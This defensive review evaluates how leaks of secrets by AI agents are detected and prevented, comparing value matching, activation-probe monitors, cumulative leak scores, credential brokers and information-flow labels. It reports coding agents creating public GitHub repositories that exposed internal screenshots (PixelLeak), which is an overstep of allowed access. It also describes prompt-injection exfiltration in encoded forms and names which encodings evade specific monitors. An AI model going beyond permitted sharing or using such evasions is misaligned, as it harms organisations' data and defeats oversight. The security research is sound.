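The test should also use different encoding software from the check. If both add the same stray line break to the secret before encoding it, the test will pass, but the check may miss a correctly encoded copy from any other program.

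Tests with a real agent also need a scorer, which decides whether a leak occurred. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a filter on replies held the leak rate at 0% across 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. The filter compares each reply with a fixed set of known secret values. By the rule of three, the true rate should be below 0.02%, but only for leaks the scorer can recognise. If a scorer uses the same plain comparison as the filter, the result will be zero even if some replies contain encoded secrets. *The Framing Gap* acknowledges this circularity in one of its tests. For a later test with unfamiliar encodings, it uses a scorer that can decode more forms than the filter can.

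A scorer can also miss leaks by checking too few places. One task in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, counts a card number as leaked only if it appears in selected output fields. In another task, the scorer can discard a real leak of an employee's email address, so the benchmark also reports an analysis that includes such cases. Lan and colleagues used observed network traffic, rather than the agent's replies, to decide whether a leak had occurred.

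Failed runs can also make a leak rate look too low. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) tests whether agents put personal details into tool calls after being told not to. Its software could recover the tool arguments from only 14 of 24 responses by Claude Haiku 4.5. The study reports a leak rate of about 21% for this model (5 of 24 sessions), the lowest of the five models. Because it reports both totals, readers can calculate the rate among the sessions it could score, which is 36% (5 of 14). A test of a detection check should count crashed or unreadable cases separately, not as successes.

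The raw output of every run is worth keeping because it allows scoring errors to be corrected later. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of content filters, originally required an exact match when it tested whether models could decode text. This rule marked genuine decodes as failures, and the researchers could correct the scores because they had saved the responses. In a leak test, the same rule could miss a secret that the agent had copied with one extra space.

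### Chauhan and Revankar's tests of single replies

In a paper presented at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Chauhan and Revankar tested three monitors: a probe of the model's internal activity, a detector for canary values, and a score that adds up small leaks over a conversation. They ran the probe on four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. The attack prompts came from four public collections, and the harmless set had 1,000 prompts, including legitimate requests to use tools.

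The probe reads values that the model computes in the last quarter of its layers, just before it writes its first word. It measures how far those values are from their usual range on harmless prompts, and a small classifier turns the distances into a score. These are the results on Qwen-7B:

| Method | AUROC | F1 | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substring search | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Fuzzy search | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
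| Comparison by meaning | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| LlamaGuard, a safety classifier | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Activation probe | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.015 |

AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the document-leak studies. Here it is the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt. It stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and the curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the alarm threshold changes. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds and does not account for how rare attacks are, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.998 can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

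The table doesn't give the share of attacks that each method caught, but the other figures limit what it could be. The probe's F1 of 0.990 and false alarm rate of 1.5% are only possible together if the test had fewer than about 1.5 harmless prompts for each attack. If substring search was tested on the same mix, its F1 of 0.51 means it caught roughly 34% to 39% of the attacks.

Chauhan and Revankar also tested ten ways of disguising a secret, all left out of the probe's training: base64, hex, ROT13, Unicode look-alikes, fragmentation, paraphrase, leet substitution (digits in place of similar letters), reversal, partial reproduction and multi-turn dripping. The text-based methods' F1 scores fell under several of these, while the probe's stayed stable.

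The published results do not measure a check that registers encoded forms of the secrets. The paper never defines its substring search and doesn't mention storing base64, hex or reversed versions. The 8% false alarm rate is also hard to explain, because a search for complete, random credentials should almost never match harmless text by chance. The search may have used short strings, or some harmless replies may have contained a credential for a legitimate reason. A search for all three base64 alignments could perform very differently on the same replies.

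The comparison may also have been unfair to the text searches. Chauhan and Revankar describe the probe's task as separating harmless prompts from prompts that seek credentials. If the model refused some of the credential-seeking prompts, its replies contained no secret for a text search to find, but the test might still have counted those replies as misses.

*Unread or Unenforced?* reports separate results consistent with LlamaGuard's weakness on encoded text. Llama Guard 3 and another classifier, WildGuard, blocked none of 100 harmful prompts in base64 and none in hex (95% confidence interval for each result, 0% to 4%). Those prompts contained harmful requests instead of secrets, but they show that a classifier may fail completely on an encoding that a few lines of software could undo.

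### The combined system

Chauhan and Revankar then tested the monitors together on a mixture of single-turn attacks, again excluding the probe's training examples:

| System | Attacks detected | False alarm rate | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 0.60 | 0.15 | 120 ms |
| Output sanitiser | 0.55 | 0.08 | 50 ms |
| Canary text detector | 0.30 | 0.00 | 2 ms |
| Canary detector and input filter | 0.82 | 0.15 | 122 ms |
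| Full system without the probe | 0.71 | 0.008 | 14 ms |
| Probe alone | 0.88 | 0.015 | 1 ms |
| Full system | 0.94 | 0.018 | 16 ms |

In a separate small test, the canary detector recognised 99% of leaked canaries. Its detection rate here was 30%, probably because most attacks did not produce a recognisable canary, as the canary formula predicts when real credentials outnumber canaries. The detector is still worth having because it raised no false alarms and adds a delay of two milliseconds. Teams that rent their model can't use the probe, so 0.71 is the more relevant figure for them.

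The probe's result also varied between tests. An F1 of 0.990 means it caught at least 98% of attacks, but in the combined test it caught 88% at the same false alarm rate. Chauhan and Revankar call the first set of results controlled-lab estimates. They knew where the credentials were in each prompt, but that information might not be available in a real deployment.

The full system raises an alarm when any of its parts does, so its output includes the false alarms from each. At a false alarm rate of 0.018, an organisation sending 100,000 harmless items a day would have 1,800 false alarms. That is too many for people to investigate, but the software could respond to weaker signals by decoding the text or asking for confirmation.

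### Slow leaks and the cumulative score

The third monitor addresses secrets that leave a little at a time. Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each. In four to eight turns of each conversation, the attacker tried to extract a small part of a secret.

| Method | Conversations detected | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Substring search | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Canary values | 0.06 | 0.00 |
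| LlamaGuard on each turn | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Cumulative score | 0.90 | 0.00 |

To compute the cumulative score, a separate small model receives the conversation after each reply, along with the real secret context and 16 decoys, and estimates which of the 17 is real. If the reply reveals nothing, the model can only guess, so it should give the real one a probability of about 1/17. A higher probability suggests that the reply contained information about the secret.

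The monitor calculates a score in bits with the formula log₂(17 × p), where p is the probability given to the real context. A pure guess (p = 1/17) scores zero, a probability of one in four scores about 2.1 bits, and certainty scores the maximum of 4.09 bits. The monitor adds up the scores, removes suspicious text when the total reaches 90% of a chosen budget, and blocks replies when the total reaches the full budget.

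The budget in this test was 10 bits. Five replies at 2.1 bits each would exceed it, so the monitor would block the fifth. A reply that revealed an entire password would score at most 4.09 bits, so two such replies would stay under the budget. The score is therefore useful only alongside a check that catches a large leak in a single reply. The score is also a learned estimate, so a total below 10 does not guarantee that less than 10 bits of the secret have leaked.

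The monitor intervened at about turn 9 on average. It missed 10% of conversations because their attacks came early and the conversation ended before the cumulative score was high enough to trigger an intervention. An attacker could also reset the score by starting a new session, unless the software kept it between sessions.

These results are preliminary. Chauhan and Revankar wrote the test themselves. It had only 50 conversations, so the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 96%. Every conversation contained attack turns, so the result of zero false blocks doesn't measure how often the monitor would interrupt a long, harmless session. The prototype also didn't cover tool-call arguments.

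The substring result of zero is not very surprising, because that method examined each reply separately, with no memory of earlier ones. The test did not include a substring search with memory, such as Pipelock's fragment buffer. The test therefore shows that some form of memory is necessary, but not that a learned score works better than a simple buffer.

### Tests of matching that decodes first

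One 2026 study does compare plain matching for a known secret with matching that also undoes encodings. In *The Framing Gap*, an agent based on GPT-4o held a made-up token, and planted text tried to make it send the token to an outside host in various forms. The researchers ran each form 20 times with no guard, with a guard that searched for the plain token, and with a guard that removed separators and undid base64, hex and reversal. These are the numbers of successful leaks implied by the reported rates:

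| Form | No guard | Plain matching | Matching with decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Hex | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Base64 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| With hyphens | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| With spaces | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| ROT13 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Caesar shift | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plain matching reduced the average leak rate across the first six forms from 56.7% to 50.0%. It stopped all the plain leaks and none of the others, so the small drop in the average does not mean a weak effect on every form. Matching with decoding stopped all leaks in these forms.

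The researchers had not prepared the second guard for the last three forms. Its leak rate on them averaged 33.3%, with 100% on ROT13 and zero on the other two. The zeros don't show that the guard worked, because the agent leaked nothing in those two forms even without a guard. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly to encode the token, it produced a correct Caesar shift every time but never correct base32.

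ROT13 is easy to add to a watch list because each value has only one ROT13 form. The example value becomes `Dm7-Yz4-Kc9!`. More generally, a test should include some encoded forms that the check's developers didn't know about when they wrote the check. Otherwise the test measures only whether the decoding code works, not how complete the list of encodings is.

This study is the best direct evidence for encoding-aware matching, but it used one secret and one model, and the agent made only one decision in each run. Repeated runs with the same token provide little evidence about other values. If the model encoded the token without surrounding text, the base64 cases also tested only alignment 0. Because the token was an artificial string, the study could not produce a useful false alarm rate.

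Tan and colleagues made a similar comparison with seven forms of a secret. Plain matching caught the complete value and two kinds of partial copy. Their improved detector also caught ROT13, hex, base64 and a copy broken up by separators. However, they searched text that tools return to the model, not text that leaves the session. In a separate test on 30 small programs, the detector found 16 of 18 problems and raised no false alarms on the 12 harmless programs. With so few harmless programs, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate is about 22%.

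Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, tested the channel that Chauhan and Revankar left out. Their software checks tool-call arguments for personal data before the tool runs, looking for patterns rather than values it already knows. After they added base64 decoding, it detected data in nine of ten disguises. It missed data split across several fields because it did not join the pieces before checking them. It also raised an alarm on 4 of 20 harmless tasks. With so few tasks, the true false alarm rate could be from about 8% to 42%, and even the lower figure would mean thousands of false alarms a day at the traffic levels used above.

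## What value matching cannot see and what covers it

Value matching misses five classes of leaks. A better check would find the value in some of them, but no search could find it in the others, because the outbound data contains nothing the defender could have worked out in advance.

| What leaves | Why matching misses it | In principle or in practice | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value nobody registered | The check has nothing to search for | In practice | Keep credentials out of the model's context |
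| A value transformed with an unknown key | The defender cannot compute the result | In principle | Refuse content that the check cannot read |
| Confidential meaning in new words | The original strings are gone | In principle | Labels that follow the data |
| An image | The check reads characters, not pixels | In practice for legible text, in principle for everything else in the picture | Text recognition, and limits on where agents can publish |
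| Data on an unread route | The check never receives it | In practice | Block every route that has no check |

### Values nobody registered

Secrets often enter a session in output that a program's author never meant a model to read. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Zhang, 2026) analysed 17,022 skills from a marketplace of 170,226, partly by running them in a sandbox with mock credentials. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. Developers often print values while debugging, and agent software feeds whatever a program prints into the model's context.

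A field-level rule won't register a password in a line of debug text, because the line has no fields. The software could use a language model to pick out sensitive strings. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* reports an F1 of 62.2% for this. If the model missed as many strings as it wrongly flagged, it missed about 38% of the sensitive strings. Automatic registration therefore helps but still misses many secrets.

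### Values transformed with a key

No prepared string can match a value that a tool has encrypted or hashed with a key the defender doesn't have, but the check can still detect content it can't read. It can hold back encrypted archives, unsupported compression formats and files whose contents don't match their stated type, unless the destination is approved for them. This also stops harmless items such as encrypted backups. A team can reduce these false alarms by applying the rule only after a session has read something sensitive, provided that the software can identify sensitive data. The rule also misses unreadable data that looks like ordinary text.

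### Meaning restated in other words

Unlike a password, which must be exact to work, an internal report can be reworded and still reveal its facts. Olejnik's *When your AI agent publishes internal data* describes an agent that apparently had access to a cybersecurity firm's internal threat-intelligence platform. It wrote an assessment based on that material, marked the source correctly, and published it on ClawdINT, an open platform for analyses by AI agents. The agent was doing its normal job, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone had attacked it. A search for registered strings might have found a copied name or phrase, but not the conclusions.

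The skip-gram method of Shapira and colleagues tolerates some rewording but still needs shared words. They note that machine learning can recognise a new document on a confidential topic, but it raises many false alarms and can't find a confidential passage inside a mostly harmless document. They also describe content tagging, in which software tags a confidential file and applies rules based on the tag. The tag remains even if another program compresses the file.

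### Screenshots and the PixelLeak case

In September 2026, the security firm Glow reported that AI coding agents had publicly posted more than 13,000 internal images on GitHub. According to Glow's *PixelLeak*, the images came from developers at over 300 organisations and were spread across more than 900 repositories. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* gives the number of organisations as 343. Some images showed customers' billing records, and others showed unreleased features.

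The leaks began when developers asked agents to change how a screen looked and give reviewers before-and-after screenshots. GitHub let people attach images through a web browser, but the agents' command-line tool could not, so some agents created a public repository and put the screenshots there.

Glow reproduced this with Claude Code and the Opus 5 model on a test version of the game Minesweeper. The agent worked out that GitHub couldn't show reviewers an image from a private repository, so it created a public repository for two screenshots. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a skill within a week. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

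In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories that employees created under their own usernames. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes a manufacturer whose security team missed the leak because the agent ran on an employee's laptop and posted outside the company's GitHub organisation. Images attached to a release also don't appear in the repository's list of files, so Glow advises companies to check releases separately.

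Text recognition software could turn the words in a screenshot into text that the check can search. It confuses similar characters, such as 0 and O, so the search would need to accept partial matches. But a picture of an unreleased feature may contain no registered value, in which case only a rule about who can see the destination would stop it.

Agents also have less reason to improvise a way to share images when they have an approved one. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) reports that GitHub added an attachment option to its command-line tool on 1 September. The option requires write access to the repository and doesn't work with GitHub Enterprise Server, so some teams need another approved method.

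Glow has a commercial interest in these findings, since it sells endpoint security, as Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* notes. Mynavi News points out that Glow didn't explain how it found or counted the images, or say whether outsiders had taken any. The laboratory test makes the mechanism credible, but the totals depend on Glow's own account.

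### Unread routes and destination allowlists

A team can add a check to a route it has overlooked, but it can't inspect every route a program might use. A destination allowlist instead blocks all traffic except to listed hosts, whether or not the data is encrypted. OpenAI's hosted containers, in which agents can run commands, have no outbound network access by default. To allow access, an administrator has to set up the organisation's allowlist, and the developer has to include a network policy in the request.

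But a list of approved hostnames would not have prevented PixelLeak, because developers need GitHub. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* describes a related attack by the security firm Noma Labs. Researchers used only a politely worded issue (a public comment on a software project) to get GitHub's own AI agent to read a private repository and post its contents publicly, without the data having to leave the approved platform.

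For services like GitHub, the allowlist should therefore name specific accounts and repositories, and distinguish private repositories from public ones. An agent could then write to the company's private repositories but not create a public one. This takes more work than filtering by hostname, because the software has to parse each request.

### Keeping the secret out of the model's context

OpenClaw, software for running agents, has a credential broker that lets the agent work with a placeholder instead of a key. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real key only when the request is going to a host approved for that key. If the agent sends the placeholder elsewhere, the broker refuses the request.

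OpenClaw also lets users add secrets without pasting them into the conversation. The agent names the secret it needs, and the user types the value into a masked prompt that writes directly to the secret store. The broker in *Caging the Agents* adds limits on the rate and size of the agent's requests, which makes bulk theft harder.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* tests a broker made by Corvic, which employs the researchers. They ran 16 probes from inside the agent's environment. The agent's code could log in to GitHub, but the key did not appear in its environment variables, its own copy of the request or any of the file locations tested. Three websites that repeat back whatever they receive did not get the key either.

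All 16 probes gave the expected security result. One connection still failed, because the broker put the key in a header and the service required it in the web address. The test was small and did not cover redirects or a compromised destination.

The researchers also scored several risks from 1 to 25 by their own judgement. With the broker, the score for a key leaking to another site fell from 20 to 4, and the score for prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. The score for a key with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because an agent can misuse a key without seeing it.

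A broker works only for values that the model doesn't need to read, such as the password an agent uses to log in to a database. It can't withhold customer records that the agent has to summarise.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control protects data that the model must read. It labels the data and restricts where anything derived from it can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that uses labels for confidentiality and trust.

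A confidentiality label can list the people allowed to read something. When the agent combines two sources, only people on both lists may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, a summary of both may go only to Ben and Carla:

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

A trust label records whether data came from a trusted source. If any part of a combination is untrusted, the whole combination is untrusted.

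In the basic version, the software works like this:

1. A tool returns data with its labels.
2. The software adds the data to the model's context and combines its labels with those already there.
3. Whatever the model writes next inherits the combined labels, because nobody can say precisely which parts of the context influenced it.
4. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with its policy and refuses the call if they don't satisfy it.

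One policy lets a message go out only if everyone who can read the destination is a permitted reader. Another allows consequential actions, such as bank transfers, only if the request is trusted.

Suppose the model reads the password `Qz7-Lm4-Xp9!`, which only the database administrators may see. It could write the password in plain text, encode it in base64, encrypt it or send it in pieces. The output has the same label in each case, so the software refuses to send it to an outside address. The software doesn't have to search the text or recognise an encoding.

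The drawback is that a single restricted document can restrict everything the agent does afterwards. FIDES reduces this problem by keeping restricted data in variables, which the model can pass to a tool by name without reading the contents. If the model's next step depends on the contents, a second model with no tools can read them and give a limited answer, such as yes or no.

For example, a user may ask the agent to check recent emails and schedule a meeting if someone requested one. The second model reads the emails, answers yes, and then extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool. The main model receives only one bit of information from the emails, which leaves almost no room for a planted instruction.

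### How well the labels worked

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, using GPT-4o. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against a basic agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on, the benchmark's scorer counted three successes, but the researchers examined them and concluded that none were real.

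That result depends on accurate labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real organisation doesn't know which fields an attacker will use, so it would have to distrust more of its data or accept some risk.

The checks also stopped many harmless tasks. These are the percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
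|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

On average, FIDES did better than the basic agent with checks added, but it completed about 41% fewer tasks than the basic agent without them. Costa and colleagues call this loss modest, which is hard to reconcile with a drop that large. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Current models are much stronger still, so the loss may now be smaller. Some of it would remain with any model, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

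FIDES also tracks only direct flows of data. Someone who can see which tools an agent calls may be able to infer confidential information from its choices, and the timing and size of messages can reveal such information too. Preventing all these leaks would require blocking almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything confidential.

Other designs track data more finely. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review from November, describes CaMeL, which separates planning from data processing and tracks which values depend on which others. A successor, multi-CaMeL, handles several agents working together and sends instructions and tool data between them through separate channels. The review also covers attempts to finish a task another way when a restriction blocks the current one.

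### Labels and value matching compared

| | Value matching | Information-flow labels |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Finds registered values in supported forms on the channels it reads | Blocks direct flows to unauthorised readers in any form, if the labels and policies are right and every route is covered |
| Over-blocking | Very little for long random values | Considerable: in the GPT-4o test, average task completion fell from 84% to 50% |
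| Engineering effort | Registration, and a search at each exit | Labels for every data source, a policy for every tool, and changes to how the agent plans |
| Typical failure | A missing value, form or channel | A missing or wrong label |

The software could have stopped the PixelLeak uploads by labelling each screenshot as readable only by company staff and blocking its upload to a public repository. But those agents worked at a command line, where one command can read and send many files. The software would have had to track data through programs that don't support labels.

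*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* describes a monitor that attempts something similar. It links the agent's messages and tool calls to the operating system's records of programs, files and network connections, so it can connect a file read to a later upload. Its F1 for identifying complete attack paths was 66.7% on ten scenarios the researchers built themselves. That may be good enough for investigating incidents, but not for blocking uploads automatically.

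Most teams could start by labelling a few highly sensitive sources, such as customer records, and use value matching everywhere else.

### Monitoring the model's internal activity

*MIRAGE*, a monitor presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, looks for signs that a model is encoding something. As the model writes, a small classifier reads the values in the model's final layer and estimates whether it is performing an encoding. MIRAGE also takes a reading just before the model starts writing, to estimate whether it will do the encoding itself or use a tool. The activation probe by Chauhan and Revankar, who also worked on MIRAGE, uses a similar principle.

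The researchers trained the classifier on eight kinds of encoding and tested it on a ninth, repeating this until each kind had been left out of training once. Average AUROC ranged from 0.975 to 1.000 across eight models. The nine kinds included paraphrase and acrostics, which leave no encoded copy of the value to search for.

The main test ran an agent based on Qwen-7B through 126 scenarios, 81 of which were attacks. The combined monitor reached an AUROC of 0.918 (95% CI 0.857 to 0.957). The first reading caught 31 attacks. The model refused another 27 and passed the encoding to a tool in the remaining 23, of which the second reading caught 19.

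*MIRAGE* compares its score of 0.918 with 0.518 for a check based on perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. A score of 0.518 is barely better than guessing, but the detailed results show that it comes from a different set of examples. On that set, *MIRAGE* scored 0.969 and measuring the proportion of digits in the text scored 0.874, so perplexity was a weak baseline.

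A perplexity check also differs from value matching because it measures only how unusual text looks and doesn't use the secret itself. The test set included base64, hex and reversed text, all of which a watch list can cover. The study doesn't compare *MIRAGE* with a search for registered values, so its results don't show which would catch more leaks.

The false alarm rate on 46 harmless tasks related to encoding was 0% with Qwen-7B, 18.8% with Mistral-7B and 100% with Phi-3.5. Phi-3.5's internal activity looked much the same whether it was explaining base64 or encoding a credential. Because there were only 46 tasks, the 0% result for Qwen-7B is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

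Like Chauhan and Revankar's probe, *MIRAGE* needs access to the model's internals, so it suits only teams that host an open model. It could help those teams detect secrets disguised in ways that no stored list can cover.

### Cheap protection or false confidence

Value matching is useful because many leaks are as simple as those in Claude Code's settings files and the NordLayer case. It can catch such leaks with little overhead and few false alarms, and without changing how the agent plans its work.

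The opposing argument is that people may trust a silent check too much. Costa and colleagues argue that critical uses, such as banking and medicine, need firm guarantees, which filters that catch attacks only some of the time can't provide. Value matching always gives the same answer for the same text, but an attacker needs only one form that it doesn't support. In *The Framing Gap*, ROT13 was such a form for the decoding guard.

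Both arguments are sound, but value matching can miss accidental leaks and catch some deliberate attacks. Used alone, it would have missed every screenshot in PixelLeak, although nobody attacked the agents. It would also catch a password that a careless attacker might send in plain base64.

False confidence in the check does the most harm when it leads a team to weaken other controls. A team that loosens an agent's permissions or destination allowlist because the check has raised no alerts may end up less safe than it was without the check.
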